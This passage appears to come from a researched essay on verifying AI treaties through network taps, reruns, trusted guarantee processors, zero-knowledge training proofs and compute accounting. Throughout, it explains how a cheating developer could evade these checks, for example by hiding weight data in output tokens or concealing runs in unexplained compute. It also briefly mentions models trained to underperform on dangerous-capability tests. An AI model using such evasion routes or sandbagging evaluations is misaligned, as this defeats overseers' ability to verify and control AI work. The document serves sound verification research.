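The first row assumes that every chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, that the developer manipulates all of them, and that each token can carry about 0.1 hidden bits despite reruns. At 40 Mbit/s, sending out a 2 TB model would take under five days. The suspect here is the developer, which already owns the servers, so it could reach this worst case much more easily than an intruder, who would have to take them over first.

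The verifier could also misuse the hashes to recover the messages. If each message were a single token, the verifier could hash every token in the vocabulary, about 200,000, and look up the match. With one specialised chip, the verifier could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten tokens per message, or hashes that cover many packets at once.

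The paper tested a simulation in Python, which processed about 39 Mbit/s. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out 40 GB/s (320 Gbit/s), about 8,000 times as much. This gap is less serious than it looks because others have built most of the parts at high speed. A research team had already cleaned traffic at 100 Gbit/s with a reprogrammed network switch, and by the paper's estimate, a configurable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash 410 Gbit/s with 13 percent of its circuits. But nobody has shown that the whole device works or that it resists attack.

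Storage shouldn't be an obstacle. In the worst case, where each token travels in its own 200-byte message, the developer would have to store 1,260 PB a year for the same cluster. The disks would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of a data center that size. Grouping tokens together would greatly reduce the storage needed.

The checks also need to cover only a small share of requests. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect misreporting in 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent probability. They estimate that a fleet of 200,000 chips serves about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,200 checks a day would cover one request in five million. Even if a rerun took 1,000 times as much compute as the original, these checks would use only about 0.02 percent of the fleet's compute. Misreporting in only 0.01 percent of records would have a 27 percent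 chance of being detected on the first day and a more than 99.9 percent chance within a month.

The paper's scope excludes several large problems, including physical monitoring of the site, the method for rerunning jobs, the rules jobs should follow, and undeclared clusters. The gateway also doesn't limit what developers can hide in incoming prompts, because users can write anything. Most importantly, it doesn't detect a secret job that sends nothing out, because there is no traffic to sample. The verifier therefore also has to account for what the chips were doing the whole time.

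### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

A verifier can treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating only if honest reruns match, and AI chips make this difficult. Because the chips round numbers, a total depends on the order of the additions. The same rounding complicates the search for weights hidden in a model's answers.

Take bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common in AI. Above 256 it can represent only every second whole number, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again:

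$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real differences are far smaller. But if one of these differences changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, every later token may differ too, because the model chooses each token based on the text so far.

One response is to set a tolerance, as Rinberg and colleagues do. The verifier measures how far honest reruns drift and chooses a threshold that they rarely cross. A looser threshold gives a cheat more room to hide data, while a tighter one falsely accuses more developers. The estimate of 0.1 bits per token also comes from Rinberg and colleagues' results, at a rate of one false flag in 10,000 tokens. At that rate, a daily sample of 3,200 answers of 500 tokens each would produce 160 false flags, so a verifier would have to judge the pattern across many answers.

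The alternative is to make reruns exact. According to Cankaya, the rounding follows entirely from five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the precision that the developer used
- how the developer split the model across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the developer can log it as a single number. The verifier can then repeat the job on the same type of chip or imitate that chip's rounding in software. Cankaya has imitated the rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but the program is a proof of concept and not yet efficient. Cankaya and colleagues also cite software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in April 2026, which makes a frontier model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

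If exact reruns work at scale, they would close the largest gap in the table of hiding places. They would also require the developer to avoid any calculation whose order depends on which chip finishes first, and to always log its settings accurately. A developer with old software or a mixed fleet might find this a considerable burden.

Even exact reruns won't remove every innocent mismatch, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and the checking software can have bugs. Detection won't deter a cheat who can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The draft doesn't specify the steps, and negotiating them may be harder than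 solving the engineering problem of rounding.

### Why small compartments make hidden training difficult

Inference and training differ greatly in what has to cross a pod's boundary. The weights and software of a model in service are frozen, so a verifier that has them can reproduce an answer from just the prompt and a few settings, which take up a few kilobytes. Training changes the weights continually, and chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging the changes.

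Training a model across several pods normally requires each pod to send far more data than serving answers does. Suppose a pod has 256 chips and each produces 2,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, the pod's answers come to about 2 MB/s. If several pods secretly trained a trillion-weight model together, each would normally share an update for every weight after every training step. At two bytes per weight, each update is 2 TB. If a step takes ten seconds, the pod has to send 200 GB/s, which is 100,000 times as much as its answers. If the developer kept to 2 MB/s, each step would take more than 11 days, and a large training run has tens of thousands of steps.

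The developer could avoid the boundary by training inside one pod. At the speeds assumed earlier for the sample job, 256 chips perform about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the US export rule, would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{17}} = 10^{9}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 32 years. A large hidden run therefore needs either far more traffic or far more time than an inference pod has. The verifier doesn't have to understand the developer's research to see this, which makes it one of the strongest arguments for measuring from outside.

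The traffic half of the argument is weaker if the verifier doesn't rerun the answers. Some training methods let groups of chips work separately and exchange updates only every few hundred steps. If the pods exchanged updates every 500 steps and compressed each one to four bits per weight, the traffic would fall by a factor of 2,000. At 2 MB/s, each step would then take an average of about eight minutes, which is slow but no longer hopeless. If the verifier reruns the answers and only 0.1 bits per token can be hidden, the pod has 6.4 kB/s for secret traffic, and the average rises to almost two days per step.

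Although compartments are good evidence against a secret frontier training run, they are poor evidence against the small experiments that improve algorithms, which a cap on capabilities research would have to limit. One pod could complete a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, enough for a good deal of fine-tuning or a small experiment, in about 28 hours. The results might be short enough to send at 6.4 kB/s, which is too slow for sharing weights but could carry about 1,600 tokens of text a second, more than enough to report which training method worked best.

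A verifier could make small runs harder by regularly wiping the pod's memory. In Cankaya's version, the pod fills all its memory with random data from the verifier, which then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A pod that kept a secret model would not have room for all the random data and would have to fetch some from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds instead of the roughly tenth of a microsecond needed to read its own memory. Wiping a pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks would take hours. A hidden run would lose its progress at every wipe, unless the developer could smuggle the training state out of the pod and back in.

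Permitted training is much harder to check in this way. Cankaya says that either the compartment would have to be as large as the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to work on the much faster cables inside the cluster. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes checking that chips only run approved models from checking that training stays within agreed limits. The first would support a complete pause in training, while the second would allow some training to continue but is arguably technically harder. Lui sees growing interest in working on inference verification first, as the plan *AI 2040* recommends, and warns against relying mainly on that approach.

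That warning seems right for the proposals closest to becoming law. Under a waiting period for new models or a cap on research, a company would still train models and run experiments legally every day. Taps that can certify only inference could not verify most of that work.

### How close this is to working

The equipment isn't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey of the field dated 1 December, concludes that the tools "aren't ready to deploy today". David is not an expert, used AI heavily in his research, and recommends Tom Milton's 23 October interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast as a better introduction. But the people who design the devices say the same about their readiness.

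The field is also small. In August, TIME reported on "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026). Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties that about 40 people attended, and writes that the work of building the field "is beginning". FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a broader meeting in May 2026, which also covered cryptographic proofs and other ways for outsiders to get evidence about AI systems.

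Some parts are commercial products. Stock exchanges already record their traffic with network taps, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 of them in Frankfurt. Other parts exist only as research. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require the traffic-cleaning part of the gateway to have its logic fixed in hardware, and nobody has built that yet. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing alone. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether fibre splitters work at the speeds of the cables inside a cluster.

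A less visible problem is that data centers carry a lot of traffic besides prompts and answers, such as engineers' remote sessions, file transfers and the messages that coordinate machines. The design works only if declared work accounts for almost all the traffic that leaves, and Cankaya asks readers how feasible that is. A developer could help answer this with little effort by measuring the traffic of one inference pod for a week and reporting how much of it a rerun could reproduce.

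Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts being comparatively cheap. Cankaya wants the full system to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets, and attacks by skilled opponents could force expensive changes.

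David expects that until such equipment works, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The taps and sealed rooms would allow the data centers to be switched back on. Even a state that opposes a pause therefore has a reason to pay for the tests now, because without them it could prove that it had stopped training only if it also stopped serving customers.

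## The case for proof from chips and cryptography

Outside measurement works least well for training that the rules allow, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster. Supporters of proof from chips and cryptography want the evidence to come from the computation itself. The developer would give the verifier a signed statement or a mathematical proof that, for example, a training run had stayed below a FLOP limit. The verifier could check the claim without seeing the weights or the training data.

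There are two main ways to produce such evidence. Trusted hardware next to each AI chip can observe the work and sign a summary of it, or the developer can build a zero-knowledge proof from records of the run. Nobody appears to have done either for a frontier training run.

### A trusted processor next to each chip

The hardware version is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. Manufacturers would add two parts to every AI chip or small group of chips.

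The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip, and part of the chip's internal state, and check them against a rule. If the work complies, the guarantee processor signs a certificate with a secret key. The secure enclosure is a tamper-proof case around the AI chip, the guarantee processor and their memory. Any attempt to open the case erases the secret key, so the device can no longer sign anything. Optionally, it also triggers a large number of microscopic fuses that destroy the AI chip.

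How strong a chip's physical enclosure must be depends on the claim it supports. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough to verify past work, because inspectors can examine it later. A promise about future work needs an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Otherwise, a state could openly break the promise by cutting out the guarantee processor and continuing to use its chips.

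The link between the guarantee processor and the AI chip matters as much as the case. A device in a spare slot on the circuit board could read the AI chip's memory, but a skilled attacker might feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read directly. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the AI chip's internal workings. One way to build an interlock is to replace the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already fits its own network cards to some Nvidia systems, so other companies may be able to do this without the chip maker's help.

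The guarantee processor is too small to repeat all the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would let it recheck about half a percent of the calculations.

Secure enclosures already exist for small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest US rating for physical security, none of them publicly broken, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose securely because they give off much more heat. It is also unclear whether even the best enclosures would withstand an attack by a state.

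### Counting FLOP across 20,000 chips

Suppose a developer wants to prove that no training run on its cluster exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the US export rule. The cluster has 20,000 chips with guarantee processors, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the speed assumed earlier for the sample job. Petrie and colleagues say that FlexHEG devices could combine their separate measurements into one claim of this kind. A simplified version might work like this:

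1. At the start of a run, the guarantee processors confirm one another's identity, set up encrypted connections and agree on a job number. Chips without the right keys can't join.
2. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 2 × 8,192<sup>3</sup> operations, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so the processor can calculate a total from the instructions the chip receives. It compares this total with the chip's power use and repeats a few of the calculations.
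3. Every hour, each guarantee processor signs a receipt with the job number, the time, the count and the hash of its previous receipt. A chip that was busy all hour has a count of about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.
4. The processors add up the 20,000 counts, which come to about 2.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP an hour, and attach the running total to the model's checkpoint.
5. After 100 days, the run ends at 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The processors sign a certificate that it used less than 10<sup>26</sup>, and only the certificate leaves the cluster.

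The verifier doesn't learn the exact total, the model's design or its training data. The hourly receipts are necessary because the claim covers every run on the cluster. Each chip should have 2,400 receipts over 100 days, including those for idle hours. A missing receipt would mean that nobody had counted that chip's work for an hour.

The running total has to stay with the checkpoint so that, as in Shavit's scheme, a developer can't pass off one long run as several short ones. Two 100-day jobs would each stay under the limit, but together they would use 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. FlexHEG devices could prevent this by encrypting the weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only other FlexHEG devices could load them and continue the count.

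A run that passes the limit on day 145 gets no certificate if the devices only verify, but if they also enforce the limit, the chips stop at that point.

Claims about a model's behaviour are harder to certify than a FLOP count. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG could also be used to certify the results of safety tests without revealing the model. But they say it is a very difficult open problem to design tests for dangerous abilities that still work when a developer has trained the model to do badly on them.

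### Chips, separate devices or people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six sources of evidence, or "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if it worked well enough. The RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review. It classes FlexHEG as a separate monitoring device because a processor built for security does the checking, whereas in the on-chip layer the AI chip reports on itself.

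| Layer | What it needs | Main weakness | How soon it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates signed by the AI chip | Much more secure chips, with firmware that owners can't secretly replace | Manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after production | Probably last, and perhaps only after owners replace millions of chips |
| Taps on data between chips, including FlexHEG | Devices that both sides have vetted, and small secure clusters to analyse the data | The strongest versions need redesigned parts next to the chip | After more research; owners could add some versions to existing chips |
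| Sensors for power, heat and electromagnetic signals | Up to one sensor per chip, and good models of what each job should look like | Large margins of error | After more research; owners could add them to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Regular contact between staff and verifiers, anonymity, rewards | A violation may involve only a few loyal people | With little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Access to staff and an agreed list of questions | Some people lie well | With little preparation |
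| National intelligence | Agents, intercepts and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings | Already in use for other agreements |

Baker and colleagues give no dates for the technical layers. They expect people to find ways around both the on-chip and the off-chip methods until research has advanced substantially.

Certificates from the chip would be the most precise evidence, because the other methods have to infer what a chip did. This is hard to infer from power readings, for example, because a chip may do useful work at less than 1 percent of its top speed or at around 90 percent, depending on the job and the software, and its power use doesn't translate simply into FLOP.

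But Baker and colleagues have little confidence in the security of current chips. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security features of its own and AMD's processors. The physical attacks on confidential computing in 2025 suggest this caution was justified. Chip manufacturers also have to trade security against speed and release dates, which is much less of a problem for a separate device used only for verification.

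The case for using people as a source of evidence is that a large training run is hard to keep secret. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, the Llama 3 paper lists 529, and the Gemini paper lists 1,254. People who build data centers or make chips might also notice signs of a large run. This evidence will weaken if AI systems take over most of the research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

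Weak layers of verification can be useful together. If three independent layers each miss a violation 40 percent of the time, all three will miss it only 6.4 percent of the time. Real layers aren't fully independent, but the dependence can help the verifier. For example, a state that wants to tamper with thousands of chips needs engineers to do it, and any of them could reveal the tampering.

### Proving a run without revealing it

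Cryptographers have tried to remove the need for trusted chips. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one in which a developer shows that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about either.

To build such a proof, software turns the calculation into a very long list of equations, called constraints, that all hold only if every step is right. It then condenses them into a short proof that the verifier can check quickly. If the method is sound, nobody can feasibly produce a proof of a false statement that passes the check, so it doesn't matter who made the chips that generated the proof.

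The problem is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier protocols prove the entire training process, from the data and a random seed through every update to the weights. By one estimate, which later researchers attribute to Baker and colleagues, this takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving one day of training would take the same cluster almost 1,400 years. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* calls methods based only on cryptography "egregiously expensive" for AI.

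Rounding makes the problem worse. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and for exact arithmetic there is a well-known shortcut for checking it. To test whether $C = AB$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

For $n \times n$ matrices, this takes roughly $n^2$ operations instead of $n^3$. But the two sides of the test add numbers in different orders, so the chips' rounding can make a correct $C$ fail. Earlier systems first converted the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so their proofs describe a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

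### A blueprint for cheaper proofs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a design in which the developer commits to everything during the training run but proves only the parts that an auditor selects.

Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights, a private description of the training procedure and any limits it promises to keep, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that this step followed the description. This first proof ties the commitment to a program that runs on the developer's chips.

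During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. A network tap hashes the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, the developer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.

The auditor can then name a step and some random positions in its results. The developer loads the saved weights and repeats the step on its own chips. It then proves that the values at those positions match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared calculation. The proof checks the chips' actual rounding, which takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

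Sampling makes these proofs practical. Fully checking one large matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, would require about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> constraints. At the proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, this would take 1,024 chips almost 14 hours. They would instead check 4,605 random entries of the result. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 10<sup>-20</sup>. If only 0.01 percent were wrong, the chance of finding at least one would be about 37 percent.

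A FLOP limit becomes a running total that each proof must update:

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f_t, \qquad F_t \le F_{\max}$$

Here $F_t$ is the total number of operations after step $t$, $f_t$ is the number in that step, and $F_{\max}$ is the limit set before the run. No valid proof exists for a step that takes the total over the limit. The auditor sees the running total and can infer the model's rough size and number of layers, but the rest of its design stays private.

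Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that applying this to training would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million run. Hashing accounts for 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Most of the rest comes from making the chips' rounding exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in a test on a seven-billion-weight model with eight chips. That test was much smaller than the training run for the model in the estimate, for which Meta used 16,384 chips. The upper end may also be more than developers would accept. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1 or 2 percent, or at 5 percent if regulations require it.

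Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs would add a fraction of a percent to the training budget, but this holds only if the auditor checks very few steps. By their figures, sampling every part of a single step takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> constraints, or seven hours on 1,024 chips. Ten such checks in a run of a million steps would have a one in 100,000 chance of including a single false step. As with Shavit's training transcripts, a forger might need only one false step. The defence is that the developer has to fabricate it during the run and make it agree with the tap.

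### What the blueprint leaves unsolved

The design is a research plan. Nobody has measured its performance at frontier scale, so the figures given for it are targets, and no outside group appears to have published a test of the design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029, if work on 13 open problems goes well.

| Area | Open problems |
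|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for checking rounded matrix multiplication; fewer constraints per operation; a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight |
| Repeatable training | Exactly repeatable attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, with less than a 5 percent slowdown; support for different makers' chips |
| Independent evidence | An open-source tap for 400 Gbit/s or more; a way to match network traffic to the declared calculation; a view of traffic inside each server; a way to tell hardware faults from cheating |
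| Other kinds of training | Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token; reinforcement learning; runs across several data centers |
| Software | A converter from ordinary training code to the private description |

Backpropagation is the biggest risk. Nobody has yet proved that it was computed correctly, in the chips' own arithmetic, for a language model with even one million weights. If doing so runs into a fundamental obstacle, the protocol would have to be redesigned. Hardware faults also cause problems, as they do for Cankaya's reruns. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and a single error looks the same as a deliberate change.

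The estimate of 2 to 10 percent leaves out some common practices. Large runs often split each matrix across the chips in a server, and the existing ways of making that exactly repeatable lose 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth between those chips. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, or reinforcement learning. The design itself therefore needs more work before it could cover a current frontier model.

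Four months later, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, still described proving a full training run as computationally prohibitive at the scale of language models. They instead prove a property of the finished model, such as how well it predicts a set of test texts, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. For the operations their tests covered, they measured 131 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights and less than half a second to check it. But a finished model's score doesn't reveal how much compute went into training it, so this method can't verify a FLOP limit.

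Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" to the sealed room, for use if the proofs mature. That seems right for now. The proofs could eventually replace the room's reruns, but both designs need the network taps.

### Chips already in use

The most immediate objection to FlexHEG is that developers have already installed millions of chips without it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the transition would therefore end between late 2030 and late 2034. Replacing chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

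Petrie and Aarne mainly reply that the hardware could be added to existing machines, for example by swapping the network cards. That would be faster, although an attacker could separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one. An even faster option is for the servers that control the AI chips to use existing confidential computing to sign a record of the software and data they load. Petrie and Aarne think this might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it, but probably not against a state with physical access.

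*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that existing hardware would be enough to verify some international agreements. So the objection applies mainly to the strictest uses. A regulator could start with signed records from today's machines, while two rival states would have to wait or rely on other evidence.

### Who makes the guarantee processor

A guarantee processor is itself a chip, and whoever designs or manufactures it could add a back door. Cankaya's design avoids mutually trusted chips for this reason. Petrie and Aarne reply that a small processor with a published design is far easier to inspect than an AI chip. Inspectors could scan randomly selected units and compare them with the design. Each device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree, so a cheat would have to compromise two suppliers.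 But each extra supplier might be able to sabotage the chip on its own.

These measures reduce the trust required but don't eliminate it, and the history of arms control electronics gives little reason to expect that two rivals would both be satisfied. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider dependence on a few chip makers a liability for any international agreement. Their proofs rely on mathematics and a public checking program, but a physical device still records the network traffic. They would let early adopters use network cards with signed firmware for this, though they acknowledge that such cards are more vulnerable to attacks through suppliers than a tap the auditor owns.

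### Who controls the off switch

A device that can stop a chip gives power to whoever sets its rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months or block the AI chip from operating. A government that controlled the updates could shut down another country's data centers by withholding an update. It could also write rules that served its own industry or suppressed uses it disliked.

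Petrie and colleagues would let the parties choose who sets the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. They would also keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A quorum protects well against one state imposing a harmful rule, but less well against states withholding a routine update. If three of five states must approve each update, any three can stop all the chips by refusing, and if all five must approve, any one of them can.

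Baker and colleagues propose a way for a verifier to keep some oversight without a veto. Chips would need regular licences to keep running, issued by a known group of the developer's own chips. The verifier would monitor communication with that group, so it would see every licence request, including any from a hidden cluster, but couldn't refuse one.

A design without the off switch would be simpler. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident case sufficient for a guarantee processor that only counts and signs. But without the switch, a state that decided to break an agreement openly could keep using its chips, which is a serious drawback if the agreement is meant to prevent a dangerous training run. The switch matters much less to a domestic regulator, which can go to court when a developer fails to produce a certificate.

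## Can the records rule out undeclared work?

Certificates, reruns and inclusion proofs all give evidence about work that the developer has declared. But if a rule forbids training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for example, a developer that broke it would not declare the run. To show that it has complied, the developer therefore has to show that its chips did no undeclared work.

Compute accounting tries to show this by subtraction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data center operator would add up its declared and verified work, compare the sum with what its chips could have done, and show that too little is left for a violation:

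$$N \times t \times a - V < R$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $t$ is the length of the period in seconds, $a$ is the number of operations a chip performs per second, $V$ is the verified work and $R$ is the size of the forbidden run. The left side is the unexplained compute. If it is smaller than $R$, the forbidden run can't have taken place on those chips in that period. If it is larger, the records can't rule out the run, though the developer may still be innocent.

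The calculation can exclude some chips. A small pod whose outside connection is too slow for joint training can't take part in a large run, so nobody needs to verify its jobs for this purpose. The same is true of a chip that is switched off.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The first difficulty is choosing a value for $a$. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents and a verifier confirms what every chip did for two weeks. At a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, the chips could have done 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If they ran at 40 percent of that speed, they did 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference is 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than three times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4's training (2 × 10<sup>25</sup>), even though the developer hid nothing.

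Counting GPU-hours avoids this problem, because a verified job gets credit for all the time it held its chips. But it misses a second program that runs on the same chips using capacity the declared job leaves spare. To detect that program, the verifier has to know how fast the declared job should run. If the job took ten hours on the developer's cluster but takes six when the verifier repeats it on identical chips, the developer has to account for the extra four hours.

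Training jobs also repeat some of their own operations. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes its data, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

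At an effective 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, that difference is 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about 10 percent of what 100,000 chips can supply in two weeks. The log has to record which results the job recalculated. Without that record, an honest developer would look as though it was hiding something, and a dishonest one could claim repeated operations that its chips never performed and use the time for another job. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so repeating every forward pass once adds about a third to the total, and an auditor should question a claim that it added half.

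Idle chips produce no output that a verifier could check. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of the company's compute is idle. At the company with 100,000 chips, that is 2.35 million GPU-hours every two weeks. Somebody has to confirm by other means, such as power readings, that the chips were idle during those hours.

Errors in converting between chip types have little effect on the amount of unexplained compute if the verifier has confirmed most of the chips' time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* that it divides each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Suppose a company has 30,000 of these chips and the right ratio for its work is 2.1. Its capacity is then 6,000 H100-equivalents lower than reported. But if the verifier has confirmed 95 percent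 of the chips' time, the wrong ratio inflates both the capacity and the verified work, so the unexplained compute is overstated by only 300 H100-equivalents. The full error matters if the capacity figure comes from a source that doesn't separate chip types, such as an electricity bill.

### What 6 percent of a cluster could train

Suppose the auditor can account for everything except the roughly 6 percent that Dean and Larsen consider achievable. With 100,000 H100-equivalents over two weeks, the capacity is

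$$100{,}000 \times 336 = 33.6\ \text{million GPU-hours},$$

of which 6 percent is about 2.02 million. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the unexplained hours amount to

$$2.02 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Seven such periods reach the estimate for GPT-4, and 34 of them, or about 16 months, reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A company could therefore stay within the 6 percent in every report and still have enough unexplained compute for a GPT-4-sized run after 14 weeks. The calculation has to cover the longest time a hidden run could last, rather than each reporting period separately. The longer that time is, the harder the inequality is to satisfy, because unexplained compute accumulates while $R$ stays the same.

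The example doesn't show that such a run would be practical, because that depends on how the unexplained hours are distributed. They equal 6,000 chips working full time, which would be a useful cluster if the hours all came from the same 6,000 chips on a fast network. If they are spread evenly across all the chips, each chip has about 1.4 unexplained hours a day, perhaps 20 minutes between two jobs and an hour after a crash. To use those gaps, a developer would have to find thousands of chips that were free at the same moment, load the training state (14 TB for the trillion-weight model), train briefly, save the state and repeat this on other chips. Loading and saving would take up much of the time.

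An auditor should therefore look at when and where the gaps occur as well as how large they are. If the scheduler's records are accurate, they show how many unexplained chips were free at the same time on the same network, and for how long. A developer whose gaps never exceed 500 neighbouring chips for an hour has a much better defence than one with the same total chip time in a single block.

Small experiments fit into scattered gaps far more easily, and the 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cover 290 runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each. Compute accounting, like measurement from outside, is much better suited to enforcing a limit on large training runs than a cap on research.

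GPT-4 also serves only as a measure of size. If algorithms have kept improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited, training a model as good as GPT-4 would now take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a seventh of the compute that goes unexplained in one two-week period. This figure is rough because it extends a rate measured up to 2023 by more than three years. Even so, a threshold that is safe today may be too high in two years, and a lower threshold needs more complete records.

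The largest developers have far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centers to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Six percent of that fleet is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the whole cluster in the example. That much hardware could do 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in two weeks and would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about four. Developers are still expanding, so the gap will grow unless the percentage falls. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of additional capacity.

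### Telling training from inference

A verifier may be able to reduce the unexplained compute without rerunning every job if physical readings from a chip show that it isn't training a model. Several research teams tested this in 2026.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as video processing. They then fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, to detect whether a chip was being used for training.

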